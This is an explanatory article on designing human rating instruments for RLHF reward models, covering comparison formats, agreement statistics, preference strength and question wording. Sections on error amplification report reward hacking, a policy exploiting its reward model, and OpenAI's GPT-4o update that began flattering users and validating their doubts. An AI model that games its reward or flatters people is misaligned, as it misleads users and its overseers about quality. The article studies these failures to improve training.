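# Designing human preference rating instruments for training reward models

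## How a rater's answer becomes a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. These people, called raters, read answers the model has written and choose the one they prefer, or mark particular faults and merits. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those judgements and can then score any answer. Further training shifts the language model, called the policy in this role, toward answers that score well. The rating instrument consists of the questions raters answer, the answer scale, the instructions and the rule that turns raters' answers into a score.

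Rating instruments differ mainly in the kind of question raters answer. An overall judgement answers one question about general quality, such as "Which is better?" A behavioural item is a question about one specified feature of a response, such as "Does it contradict itself?"

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) discusses RLHF alongside a newer technique in which a program checks whether an answer to a maths or coding problem is right. Human ratings matter most where no such check exists, for style and for preferences that are hard to quantify. The recipe that Lambert treats as canonical comes from OpenAI, where Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used it to build InstructGPT with the help of about 40 contractors (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022).

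### One prompt, from question to score

Suppose a user writes: "In three sentences at most, explain why the sky turns red at sunset." The policy produces two responses.

Response A: "Great question! Sunsets are one of nature's loveliest sights. As the sun goes down it cools, and a cooler sun gives off redder light. That glow then spreads across the whole sky. Dust and cloud make the colours richer still."

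Response B: "Near the horizon, sunlight crosses much more air than it does at noon. The air scatters most of the blue out of the beam, so the light that reaches the eye is mostly orange and red."

A is friendly, runs to five sentences and is wrong, since the sun does not cool in the evening. B is correct and a little dry. A rater reads both and answers the question "Which is better?" All that goes into the dataset is one bit: A over B, or B over A. (To collect such bits faster, Ouyang and colleagues had raters rank between four and nine responses at a time. A ranking of nine yields 36 pairs.)

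The reward model is usually a language model with its last layer replaced, so that it puts out a single number in place of text. Call its scores for the two responses a and b. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons, turns the scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

The prediction depends only on the gap a − b between the two scores, so scores of 5.1 and 4.0 give the same prediction as scores of 1.1 and 0. Ouyang and colleagues could therefore shift the whole scale so that human-written answers averaged zero.

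Now let 100 raters judge the pair, and let 75 of them prefer A. The gap that reproduces this split is the logarithm of the odds, ln(0.75 / 0.25) = ln 3, or about 1.10. Training finds it by minimising a loss, which for each recorded choice is

loss = −ln P(chosen response preferred to rejected response)

With a gap of zero, the loss for every choice is ln 2, about 0.69. With a gap of 1.10, the loss is 0.29 for each choice of A and 1.39 for each choice of B, for an average of 0.56. No other gap gives a lower average. The slope of the average loss is the predicted share for A minus the observed share, so it is zero only when the two are equal.

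The number 1.10 doesn't distinguish between a hundred people who all lean mildly toward A and might answer differently on another day, and a hundred people of whom 75 are certain of A and 25 are equally certain of B. A single score per response also can't represent a cycle, in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) starts from this limitation.

Real datasets also tend to have one label per pair, not a hundred. With a single label, the loss keeps falling however large the gap grows, and the gap is limited only by other pairs that have similar features but different verdicts. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, trained a reward model on only the tenth of their data with the strongest preferences. The loss quickly dropped to zero, and the model had learned surface patterns.

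### The same pair under two kinds of question

Here is what the sunset pair looks like under an overall judgement and under five behavioural items.

| Question | Response A | Response B | What the answer leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which is better? | 75 of 100 raters | 25 of 100 raters | Every reason for the choice |
| Does it keep to three sentences? | No | Yes | Whether the user would mind the extra two |
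| Does it make a false factual claim? | Yes | No | How much of the answer rests on the claim |
| Does it mention the scattering of light? | No | Yes | Whether the explanation is right |
| Does it open with praise or small talk? | Yes | No | Whether the reader likes that |
| Does it contradict itself? | No | No | Any difference between the two |

Most raters prefer A, but every item that separates the responses favours B, if small talk counts as a fault. A reward built on the overall judgement would therefore push the policy toward a false explanation, while a reward built on the items would push it away. Items are not necessarily better, though, because the overall judgement captures A's warmth and would capture any other merit that the item writer forgot to list. Someone also has to decide how much a false claim weighs against two surplus sentences before the items can be used as a reward.

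When Ouyang and colleagues evaluated their models, raters scored each response from 1 to 7 for overall quality and answered eleven yes/no questions, including whether it invented facts or denigrated a protected class. The team trained the reward model only on rankings of responses. An earlier version of the form had asked whether a response was "potentially harmful", but the team dropped that question because raters had to speculate about how somebody would use the text. All but four of the faults covered by the yes/no questions turned up too rarely in ordinary traffic for the team to tell the models apart.

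### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how much repeated or independent ratings of the same response agree. Validity is how well a rating reflects the property it is meant to measure. An item can be reliable without being valid. For example, raters would almost always agree on the answer to "Does it mention the scattering of light?" But the item is not a valid test of whether a response explains sunsets correctly, because a response claiming that the cooling sun scatters red light over the clouds would pass, and a correct explanation that uses other words might fail.

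Overall judgements can fail in the same way. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, describe a rater who always reads "helpful" as "informative" when the designers also had emotional support or practical advice in mind. This rater gives the same answers when tested twice, so a consistency check doesn't reveal the mismatch with what the designers meant.

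Raters often disagree in their overall judgements. Ouyang and colleagues report that their raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and Wang and colleagues cite about 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowd workers. The same person may also judge differently on another day. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how assistants should use what they remember about a user, ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and favoured the same response in 68.0% of them. The sample was small and the subject personal, but the result led the study to test models only on pairs where raters had called one response "much better".

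Careful raters can still agree only 60% to 70% of the time. Two people drawn at random from the sunset raters agree with probability 0.75² + 0.25², or 62.5%, and no model can predict an individual's choice on that pair more than 75% of the time. The InstructGPT reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of choices by raters whose data they were trained on and 69.6% of choices by other raters.

Raw agreement flatters questions with lopsided answers, because two raters who nearly always say "yes" will often coincide by luck. Cohen's kappa, a statistic named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this:

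κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters check 100 responses for compliance with a length limit. Each says "yes" to 90. They give the same answer on 90 responses, both saying "yes" to 85 and "no" to 5. Chance alone would produce agreement of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. Kappa is this low because each rater found ten violations, but only five of them were the same. If "yes" and "no" had been equally common, the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80.

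If raters pick each side of a pair half the time and there are no ties, the InstructGPT raters' 72.6% agreement corresponds to a kappa of 0.45. After correcting for chance agreement, a behavioural item with 90% agreement may be no more reliable than an overall judgement with 73%.

### Why small errors grow in training

When someone uses ratings to compare two finished models, overvalued and undervalued responses partly cancel out. Training is different because the update rule, as OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes it, makes higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. Some of the responses that become more likely have scores that are too high, so training is in effect a search for whatever the reward model overvalues.

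The size of the effect follows from the usual training objective, which is to maximise the reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. A constant τ sets the strength of the penalty. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives the exact solution:

new probability of a response ∝ old probability × e^(reward / τ)

If a reward model scores friendly openings 0.1 too high, its predicted preference for the friendlier of two otherwise equal responses rises from 50% to 52.5%, a difference too small to detect in most rating studies. With τ at 1, the ideal solution raises the odds of a friendly opening by about 11%. With τ at 0.02, it multiplies them by e⁵, or about 148, so odds of 1 to 100 become about 3 to 2. Actual training stops short of the ideal solution but moves in that direction.

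In a similar case, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' growing habit of putting goblins and gremlins into metaphors to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, this reward scored responses with creature words higher than responses to the same problem without them. The personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, and the habit then spread to responses where the user had not selected that personality. OpenAI does not say that human raters contributed to this reward, so the case is evidence about optimisation, not about rating.

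Reward hacking is any rise in the measured reward without a matching rise in the quality it stands for. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. A policy that hacks its reward may score well on new prompts too, but without a matching improvement in quality. Lambert illustrates this with a 2022 experiment by Bai and colleagues, who split a set of preferences in half and fitted a reward model to each half. They trained a policy against one model, and after about 150,000 training samples its gains on that model no longer carried over to the other. The other model is also only a stand-in for human judgement, so the comparison would not reveal errors common to both halves.

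### Three sources of distortion

A bad reward can come from honest mistakes by raters, from careless or strategic raters, or from the policy exploiting the reward model. Each cause needs a different remedy.

**Honest error.** A rater who believes that the sun cools at dusk will choose A in good faith. Hiring more raters who share that belief makes the estimate more precise but no more correct. Ghafouri and colleagues add that people often answer without having an opinion, or form one on the spot from whatever is in front of them. In two datasets, they found that such inconsistency skews answers in a particular direction. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The choice of raters therefore matters a good deal, but the filtered verdicts may not be the true ones, since consistent raters can still be wrong.

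To find bad labels, Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on the same Anthropic data. For about a quarter of the pairs, the models' average score gap between the two responses contradicted the human label. A reward model trained only on the fifth of pairs with the most suspect labels did worse than guessing, and reversing those labels improved it. However, GPT-4 had cleaned the labels in the test set, so the test results partly measure agreement with GPT-4.

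Careless raters answer without reading. If 20 of the 100 sunset raters toss a coin, A's share falls from 75% to 70% and the score gap from 1.10 to 0.85, though A still scores higher. Contradictory labels may also teach a reward model to rely on irrelevant cues such as text format. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports this tendency from early experiments with models trained on a mix of opposite preferences. Attention checks catch some careless raters. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* discarded 151 of its 972 judgements because of failed checks, incomplete pairs and other abnormal behaviour.

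Strategic raters read the responses but give the answer that serves their own purpose, such as steering the model toward a view they hold. If 20 of the 100 raters vote for B whatever they think of it, A's share drops to 60% and the gap to 0.41. This shrinks the gap much more than raters who choose at random do, and a repeat test will not detect it, because a rater with a fixed aim gives the same answer each time.

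The policy can exploit the reward model even when every rater's label is right. The reward model learns from responses that earlier models wrote, but training then moves the policy toward responses unlike any the raters have seen, and the reward model may score these wrongly. One remedy is to have raters judge the policy's new responses and then refit the reward model. Ouyang and colleagues did this to some extent, although most of their comparisons still came from models at the earlier, supervised stage.

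Fresh ratings also help to show whether a problem comes from the reward model or from the ratings. If the reward climbs while raters see no improvement in the new responses, the policy is exploiting the reward model. If raters like the new responses but closer inspection finds them worse, the fault lies in the ratings. Something close to the second case happened in April 2025, when OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes to the rewards for GPT-4o and the model began to flatter people and validate their doubts. The users who tried the update before its release seemed to like it, but some of OpenAI's expert testers thought it felt slightly off.

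## Comparing, ranking and scoring responses

Each rater of the sunset pair recorded one bit. They could have recorded more, but that would have taken more time or required an assumption about how people use a scale. In the table, k is the number of responses a rater sees at once.

| Format | What the rater does | What survives | Usual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice between two | Picks the better response | The direction of one preference | Bradley–Terry loss |
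| Ranking of several | Puts k responses in order | The direction of all k(k − 1)/2 pairs | Bradley–Terry loss on each pair, or a loss on the whole order |
| Best and worst of a set | Marks the top and the bottom response | The direction of 2k − 3 pairs | Bradley–Terry loss on those pairs |
| Numerical score | Grades each response, say from 1 to 5 | A level for each response, in coarse steps | Squared error |
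| Choice with strength | Picks the better response and says by how much | A direction and a rough size | Bradley–Terry loss with a margin or a weight |

### Choices, rankings and best–worst sets

A choice shows which of two responses should score higher, but not whether either is good. A rater who sees two false explanations of the sunset still picks one. The model's prediction of the choice depends only on the gap between the two scores, so adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt doesn't change the prediction, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out. Two responses that each score 3 on different prompts therefore may not be equally good.

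Reward models trained only on comparisons sometimes match people's grades of individual responses, although the mathematics doesn't guarantee it. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's researchers trained reward models this way, then had three people grade each of a set of responses from 1 to 7. The rewards tracked the grades well, presumably because one network scores responses to every prompt, so what it learns about good answers to some prompts carries over to others.

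Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) argue in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment* that a reward model only has to put responses in the right order, whatever the size of the gaps between their scores. As an alternative to the Bradley–Terry loss, they propose training an ordinary classifier to predict, from one response at a time, whether the rater chose or rejected it. The right order is enough for best-of-n selection, in which the policy writes n responses and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. But it isn't enough for training with a drift penalty, where a response's new probability depends on e^(reward / τ), so doubling every gap has the same effect as halving τ.

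Ranking nine responses takes less reading than judging the same 36 pairs one by one, which would require a rater to read each response eight times. But the 36 pairs from a ranking are not independent. Nine responses have 362,880 possible orders, so a ranking carries at most about 18.5 bits of information, compared with up to 36 bits for 36 independent binary judgements. Misreading one response can also corrupt all eight pairs that include it. Ouyang and colleagues kept all the pairs from one ranking in a single training batch because their reward model overfitted when they shuffled the pairs into the dataset.

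A ranking also can't contain a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. A rater whose separate choices would form a cycle has to break it, and the data will contain no trace of it. A loss for the whole ranking can be derived from the Plackett–Luce model, which treats the ranking as a series of picks from the responses still left, each with probability proportional to e^score. For two responses, it reduces to the Bradley–Terry model.

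Raters who mark only the best and worst responses don't have to rank the ones in the middle, where differences are often smallest. The two marks determine the order of five of the six pairs in a set of four responses, but only 15 of the 36 pairs in a set of nine, so the format suits small sets.

### Scores

A reward model usually learns scores by regression. It predicts a number, and the loss is the squared error:

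loss = (predicted score − rater's score)²

Regression with a squared-error loss trains the model to predict the mean of the raters' scores. If half the raters give the friendly sunset answer a 5 and the other half give it a 1 because they spotted the error, the model learns a 3, the same score it would learn if every rater had given the answer a 3. Regression also treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5. A model can instead predict a probability for each grade with a cross-entropy loss, an approach that *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) describes among earlier methods. Training a policy then requires converting those probabilities into a single number.

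A more practical problem is that scores crowd at the top of the scale. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, asked crowd workers to score responses from Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-following model, from 1 to 7. About 80% of the responses scored above 4, and workers gave a large proportion of them a 7. When two responses both get a 7, their scores give the reward model no information about which is better. Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026), in *The Benefits of Diversity*, call this saturation and consider it most damaging where the order of the best items matters. That is largely the case in reward training, because training pushes the policy toward the top of the scale.

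### Strength of preference

Meta's raters for *Llama 2* chose one of two responses and then marked it as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (which also covered "unsure"). The most common practice, according to Lambert, is to throw such information away and keep only the direction. Meta's researchers used it by adding a margin m to the loss:

loss = −ln σ(a − b − m), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

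The chosen response has score a and the rejected one has score b. In the larger of the two versions tested, the margin m ranged from 3 for "significantly better" to 0 for "negligibly better". If the chosen response leads by 1.10, the ordinary loss is 0.29, but with m at 3 it is 2.04, so training keeps pushing the two scores apart.

Adding a margin raised accuracy on held-out helpfulness comparisons only slightly, from 62.5% to 62.9% with the large margin and 63.0% with a smaller one. Most of the improvement came from "significantly better" pairs, where the large margin raised accuracy from 79.1% to 80.7%. The margin also split the rewards into high and low clusters, which the researchers saw as a possible problem for reinforcement learning. Lambert reports that the Llama 3 team removed the margin term after its benefit diminished with scale.

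Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, put the strength outside the logarithm:

loss = −m ln σ(a − b)

They call this the scaled loss, and it can lead to a very different reward. Suppose the 75 raters who prefer the friendly sunset answer find it slightly better (m = 1), while the 25 who prefer the correct answer find it much better (m = 3). Under the scaled loss, each of the 25 votes counts three times, so both sides have a total weight of 75 and the best reward gap is zero. Under the margin loss, the best gap is 1.71 in favour of the friendly answer, which is more than the 1.10 that comes from ignoring strength. The margins make each side pull for a wider gap in its own direction, but the pull of a single vote is limited, and the minority's votes are already close to that limit.

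The scaled loss therefore lets a minority with strong preferences offset a majority with mild ones. This helps if the minority knows something the majority doesn't, as it does here, but does harm if some raters favor strong wording or have learned that strong votes count for more.

### Ties and forced choices

When raters may answer "equal", the designer has to decide what the reward model does with a tie. Bansal and colleagues dropped ties before training. Nakano and colleagues, whose method *A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment* (2025) describes, trained on them by averaging the log-probabilities of the two possible verdicts:

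loss = −½ ln P(A preferred) − ½ ln P(B preferred)

The loss on a tied pair is lowest when the two responses have equal scores, so training on ties pulls their scores together. Without ties in the training data, the model is freer to give different scores to responses that raters could not tell apart.

Neither Meta nor Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (HelpSteer2-Preference) offered raters a plain "equal" option. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues wanted raters to commit to a choice and look harder for small differences. If indifferent raters choose at random, forcing them to choose does little lasting harm, because their votes cancel once there are enough of them. But a shared habit, such as picking the friendlier answer, biases the result however many raters there are. Suppose that, of 100 raters, 20 prefer the friendly answer, 20 prefer the dry one and 60 don't care. If all 60 pick the friendly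 answer, it wins by 80 to 20 and gains a score gap of 1.39 that comes entirely from raters who had no preference.

Instructions can replace raters' habits with a rule, but the reward model then learns that rule. For example, the HelpSteer2-Preference guidelines told raters to prefer the shorter of two answers that were otherwise tied. If raters follow this rule, the reward model learns to favour brevity even where they saw no difference in quality.

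Even when raters must pick one response, their choices can average out to a tie. This happened for 22% of the pairs in HelpSteer2-Preference, and the team excluded them from training. Meta's helpfulness reward model predicted 80.7% of "significantly better" choices but only 54.7% of "negligibly better" ones, which is barely above chance. The share of such near-ties grew as the policy improved.

Comparisons may be unsuitable for some properties. Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, ran a pilot in which annotators judged whether chatbot replies were reasonable. Annotators struggled to say which of two reasonable replies was more reasonable. The team concluded that forcing the comparison would add noise and lower agreement, so they switched to a yes/no question. They give no agreement figures for the pilot, and they were building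 an evaluation set, not a reward model. Still, the same difficulty is plausible for any property where a response only has to be good enough.

### When scores and choices disagree

People can favour one option when choosing and another when scoring, even when their knowledge stays the same. In a classic experiment published in 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic paired bets that offered a good chance of a modest win with bets that offered a small chance of a large one. People often chose the safer bet, yet asked a higher price for the long shot when they valued each bet separately. Psychologists call this result preference reversal. Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed that people who set a price start from the amount they could win and adjust too little for the odds.

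Something similar could happen with the sunset pair. A rater who sees the answers one at a time may find nothing wrong with the friendly one and give it a 5, then give the dry one a 4. If the answers appear side by side, the rater may notice that the explanations contradict each other, ask which is true, and choose the dry one.

Bansal and colleagues tested how often scores and pairwise comparisons of language model responses disagree. They recruited 26 crowd workers, 13 for each format, to judge 500 pairs of Alpaca responses. One group scored each response on its own from 1 to 7. The other group compared the responses in pairs, which the study calls rankings, and could answer "equal". Four workers judged each item, and the analysis combined three of the four judgments. The researchers then converted the scores into preferences and checked them against the direct comparisons.

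The result they emphasise is a disagreement rate of about 60%. Their introduction gives 58% for people and 59.4% for GPT-3.5, but their detailed tables have these figures the other way round. The table for people breaks down as follows:

| Outcome for the 500 pairs | Share |
|---|---|
| Both formats favour the same response | 27.3% |
| Both formats record a tie | 13.3% |
| Scores tie, direct comparison picks a winner | 27.5% |
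| Scores pick a winner, direct comparison ties | 17.5% |
| The formats favour opposite responses | 14.2% |

The two formats picked opposite winners in 14.2% of the pairs, and in another 45.0% only one format recorded a tie. Most of the disagreement therefore reflects how finely each format separates responses. But where both formats picked a winner, they picked opposite winners about a third of the time.

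Some of this disagreement may come from the raters rather than the format, because the two groups consisted of different people, and people disagree within a single format too. Bansal and colleagues measured agreement on direct comparisons, giving half credit if only one side said "equal", and found 62.7% agreement between one worker and the combined verdict of three others. The same scoring across formats gives 40.6% plus half of 45.0%, or 63.1%. Changing the format seems to reduce agreement about as much as changing the rater. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since two combined verdicts should agree more often than one person and a combined verdict, so the format may still have some effect. But the 14.2% can't count as preference reversal in Lichtenstein and Slovic's sense, which requires the same person to give both answers.

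The study's second finding concerns evaluation. The researchers trained one reward model on scores and another on pairwise comparisons, using feedback from GPT-3.5 because they had too little human feedback. Each reward model picked the best of 64 Alpaca responses to each of 553 new prompts. People then used both formats to judge the picks against answers from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model. The table shows the gain in win rate over a random Alpaca response.

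| How people judged the responses | Reward model trained on scores | Reward model trained on comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Direct comparison | +5.3 points | +11.2 points |
| Separate scores | +5.0 points | +4.3 points |

The reward model trained on comparisons looked clearly better only when people compared responses. When they scored responses, the other reward model led by 0.7 points, or about four prompts. Coarse scores produce more ties, and a tie counted as half a win, so scoring would shrink any gap between models. This may explain part of the comparison-trained model's fall from 11.2 to 4.3, but not why the other reward model lost almost nothing. A team that both trains and evaluates with comparisons should at least check whether its gains also appear in a different format.

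### Scores and preferences from the same raters

*HelpSteer2-Preference* comes closer to a fair comparison of scores and preferences as training data, because each rater gave both. Raters saw a prompt and two responses. They scored each response on a five-point scale for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, then stated a preference with one of three strengths and wrote down their reasons. They could also declare both responses invalid. Three to five raters judged each pair.

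Scores and preferences agreed far better than in Bansal's study. The correlation between the difference in helpfulness scores and the final preference was 0.90, as one would expect from raters who had just scored both responses and didn't want to contradict themselves. Where the helpfulness scores were equal, raters still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of the pairs, so the comparison picked up differences too small for a five-point scale.

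Agreement on the preferences was modest at first, with a weighted kappa of 0.489, a measure that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues then kept the three most similar votes for each pair and removed pairs on which even these differed widely, which raised kappa to 0.843. Dropping the pairs that averaged zero raised it to 0.878. Selecting similar votes is bound to raise kappa, so 0.489 better reflects how well the raters agreed.

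The team trained all its reward models from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks that each contain a better and a worse response.

| What the reward model learned from | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness scores, by regression | 93.0 |
| Direction of preference only | 91.5 |
| Direction, with strength as a margin | 91.5 |
| Direction, with strength as a weight (scaled loss) | 92.7 |
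| Helpfulness scores first, then the scaled loss | 93.7 |

Scores and preferences worked about equally well, provided the loss made good use of preference strength. Combining them with the scaled loss added 0.7 points over regression alone. Combining them with the ordinary loss (92.7) or the margin loss (93.0) did not beat regression, so the benefit of having both kinds of data depended on the scaled loss.

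Training on raters' written reasons did not improve the model's score. The team trained a model to write a comparison of the two responses and then name the winner, using up to three raters' explanations per pair. It scored 88.1, while a model trained to name the winner without an explanation scored 90.0. The explanations were free-form and covered only about 6,600 tasks, and the team notes that more structured ones might give a different result. Reasons may still be worth collecting when someone needs to check why a rater made a choice.

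### Results with models as judges

A language model may react to a rating format differently from a person. When GPT-3.5 judged about 42,000 pairs for Bansal and colleagues, its scores and direct comparisons favoured opposite responses in only 8.9% of pairs. In another 49.1%, one format produced a tie and the other a winner. GPT-3.5 judged the responses equal in 47.1% of direct comparisons, while people did so in 30.9%. Some of the model's ties arose because the researchers asked about each pair in both orders and recorded a tie whenever the verdict flipped.

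*TrustRoboReward* (2026), a more recent robotics study, compares reward models with human ratings of robot behaviour on 1,000 test cases. The study's own model had a rank correlation with the human ratings of 0.55 when it compared two attempts and 0.42 when it scored one. Every other model tested also did better when comparing two attempts. Because the study measured models against human ratings, it does not show that people themselves judge better in pairs.

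Recording preference strength also appears to help less when the evaluation is of a trained policy. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues trained three policies directly on the preferences, without a reward model, using the ordinary, margin and scaled losses. The policies scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9 respectively on Arena Hard, which GPT-4-Turbo judges, with an uncertainty of nearly three points each way.

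### Choosing a format

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) notes that comparisons are popular largely because people are assumed to find them easier than scores. This is doubtful for long texts. Fageot and colleagues point out that a comparison requires the rater to keep two responses in mind, while a score can take one click. They also say that most published studies nonetheless favour comparisons.

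Asking raters to choose between two responses is a sensible default when responses are long and the budget should cover as many prompts as possible. Meta used this method mainly for its prompt coverage. Ranking makes more sense when responses are short and good prompts are scarce. Best–worst marking is worth considering for sets of four or five responses if the order of the middle ones matters little.

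Scores are the better choice when the task requires an absolute level, such as discarding poor responses before training on the rest. A regression model trained on HelpSteer2 scores outputs numbers roughly between 0 and 4, where 4 means perfectly helpful. The same team's best preference-trained model gave rewards from −33.5 to 2.65 on RewardBench, a scale that must be calibrated before anyone can set a quality threshold on it. A yes/no score is enough for a property that a response either has or lacks.

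Rating the strength of a preference takes one more click once the rater has read the responses. Strength is worth recording even if the loss doesn't use it, because it shows which pairs the rater found nearly equal.

If the budget allows two formats, raters can score many responses cheaply and use comparisons to distinguish among the best. Fageot and colleagues fit scores and comparisons with one model by treating a score as a comparison with an imaginary response, whose level the model learns from the data. In their simulations, mixing the formats worked better than using either alone at the same cost when the order of the top items mattered most and an algorithm chose which top items to compare. The simulated raters followed the general form of the statistical model, so mixing formats may help less with real raters.

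## Wording the question about overall quality

Whatever the format, raters need to know what "better" means. Projects' explanations have ranged from one line to several pages, and most have left the hardest trade-offs to the rater.

### What projects have told raters

OpenAI's early instructions for rating news summaries were almost circular. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), raters read an article and picked the best summary, and one mark of a good summary was being "useful and a good summary in general". When the researchers later checked labels on two of their tasks, a researcher and a rater had picked the same option 44% of the time on one and 38% on the other, compared with 25% for random picks among four options. Vague wording may have contributed to the low agreement, but so may the very fast turnaround that the project needed from its outside contractor.

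*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) asked raters comparing summaries to consider six qualities: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style. Qualities near the top of the list generally counted for more, but there was no fixed rule for trading one against another. Raters would learn how to do this "through practice and feedback on our website". Because they relied partly on the researchers' feedback, nobody could reproduce the ratings from the written instructions alone.

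*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) defined each of the three qualities it used to judge summaries. A summary had good coverage if it contained only important information and left out nothing more important. It was accurate if everything in it reflected the passage, and coherent if it made sense to a reader who ignored the passage. The definition of coherence is unusually helpful because it also specifies what the rater should look at.

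For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues had raters consider whether responses were helpful, truthful and harmless. Raters put helpfulness to the user first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A rater who spots the mistake in the friendly sunset answer but still finds it more helpful could therefore choose it for training and reject it in the evaluation. In borderline cases, raters had to imagine which response they would rather receive from a customer assistant trying to help them.

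In 2022, Anthropic's Bai and colleagues gave raters far more freedom, largely letting crowd workers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) quotes their explanation of this choice. They hoped that varied data and the wisdom of the crowd would make it about as cost-effective as collecting a smaller dataset and checking it more closely.

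*HREF* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) includes a fuller guideline. It was written for a benchmark, not for training a reward model, but raters also chose between two responses, with ties allowed. They considered whether each response followed the instruction precisely, was helpful, sounded natural and was accurate, and which one appealed to their own aesthetics. The guideline doesn't rank these considerations.

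It does include two worked examples. In one, a single sentence about the AK-47 rifle is preferred to a paragraph of background. In the other, both responses get an average wrong, and the rater should pick the one closer to the correct figure. A rater who learns from these examples will favour brevity and give credit for near misses. The list of considerations already treats verbosity and unrelated information as faults, but the rule about near misses appears only in the example.

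Instructions may also change during a project, as they did continuously for *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023). Annotators may then be answering different questions before and after a change, so it is worth storing the version of the instructions with each label.

### Choices hidden in "Which is better?"

Raters can judge responses from several standpoints, including their own and the user's. Lyu and colleagues told raters that the researchers wanted to learn which chatbot responses the raters preferred. A rater who takes that literally and already knows why sunsets are red might choose a friendlier answer because it is nicer to read. But the user may need an explanation they can repeat in class the next day. Asking raters to judge for the user takes that need into account, but raters then have to guess who the user is.

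The question could also ask raters to predict what other people would choose. AlpacaEval, an automatic benchmark, instructs a language model to give the ranking that most people would give. This wording suits forecasts of popularity, but it can lead raters to disregard what they know. Someone who knows that the sun doesn't cool at dusk might still choose the friendly answer that says it does, expecting most people to miss the mistake.

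When raters judge an answer also matters. Lyu and colleagues' raters had to consider accuracy, but the guideline didn't tell them to look anything up, and they spent about three minutes per comparison on average. Raters can reasonably judge on a first reading whether an answer is clear or pleasant, but they can't reliably judge a claim that they can't check from memory. Confounds such as length and confidence can also have more influence on a first reading.

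Instructions must also say what to do when one response is more useful and the other more accurate. If truth always comes first, a long, helpful answer with one wrong date loses to a short answer that is correct but useless. Ouyang and colleagues' evaluation instructions made an exception that let raters favour a much more helpful response if it was only slightly less truthful or harmless and the subject was not a high-stakes one, such as medical or legal advice. This is more sensible than a strict ranking, but raters must still decide for themselves what "much" and "slightly" mean.

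### An experiment on the wording

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested whether the wording of the question changes people's choices. They used a delivery game on a grid instead of text so they could teach every participant exactly what each event was worth. Participants chose between two short stretches of a van's route.

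People could judge a stretch of the van's driving by its partial return, which is the sum of the rewards collected along it. They could also judge it by its regret, which is how far it falls short of the best possible driving, counting the rewards the van can still earn afterwards.

Suppose the van loses 1 point per move, earns 1 point per coin, and earns 50 points for reaching the goal. Each coin can be collected only once. The van starts four moves from the goal. On the direct route, it makes three moves toward the goal and collects no coins. On the coin route, it makes three moves directly away from the goal and collects a coin on each move.

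| | Direct route | Coin route |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return of the three moves | −3 | 0 |
| Moves left to the goal | 1 | 7 |
| Best final total still possible | 46 | 43 |
| Regret | 0 | 3 |

Someone who judges by partial return prefers the coin route, and someone who judges by regret prefers the direct one. If these numbers are used as the scores in the Bradley–Terry formula, with regret counted as negative, each rule gives its preferred route a 95% probability of being chosen. Training a reward model on the wrong rule would therefore teach it the wrong rewards, even when the person answered honestly.

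The wording experiment had three groups of nine people. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" A second group answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", which was meant to encourage judgement by partial return. The third answered "Which path reflects better decision-making?", which was meant to encourage judgement by regret. Each person judged 50 pairs. The team recruited 60 people in total and discarded the data of 33 who failed checks of comprehension or attention.

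In other experiments in the study, the team used stronger measures, either training people to apply one of the rules or displaying each path's partial return or regret next to it. The table shows how often each rule correctly predicted people's choices, first in the control group and then in the group the team tried to influence.

| What the team changed | Partial return: control → influenced | Regret: control → influenced |
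|---|---|---|
| Only the question | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |
| Training in the rule | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training in the rule, then a different game | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
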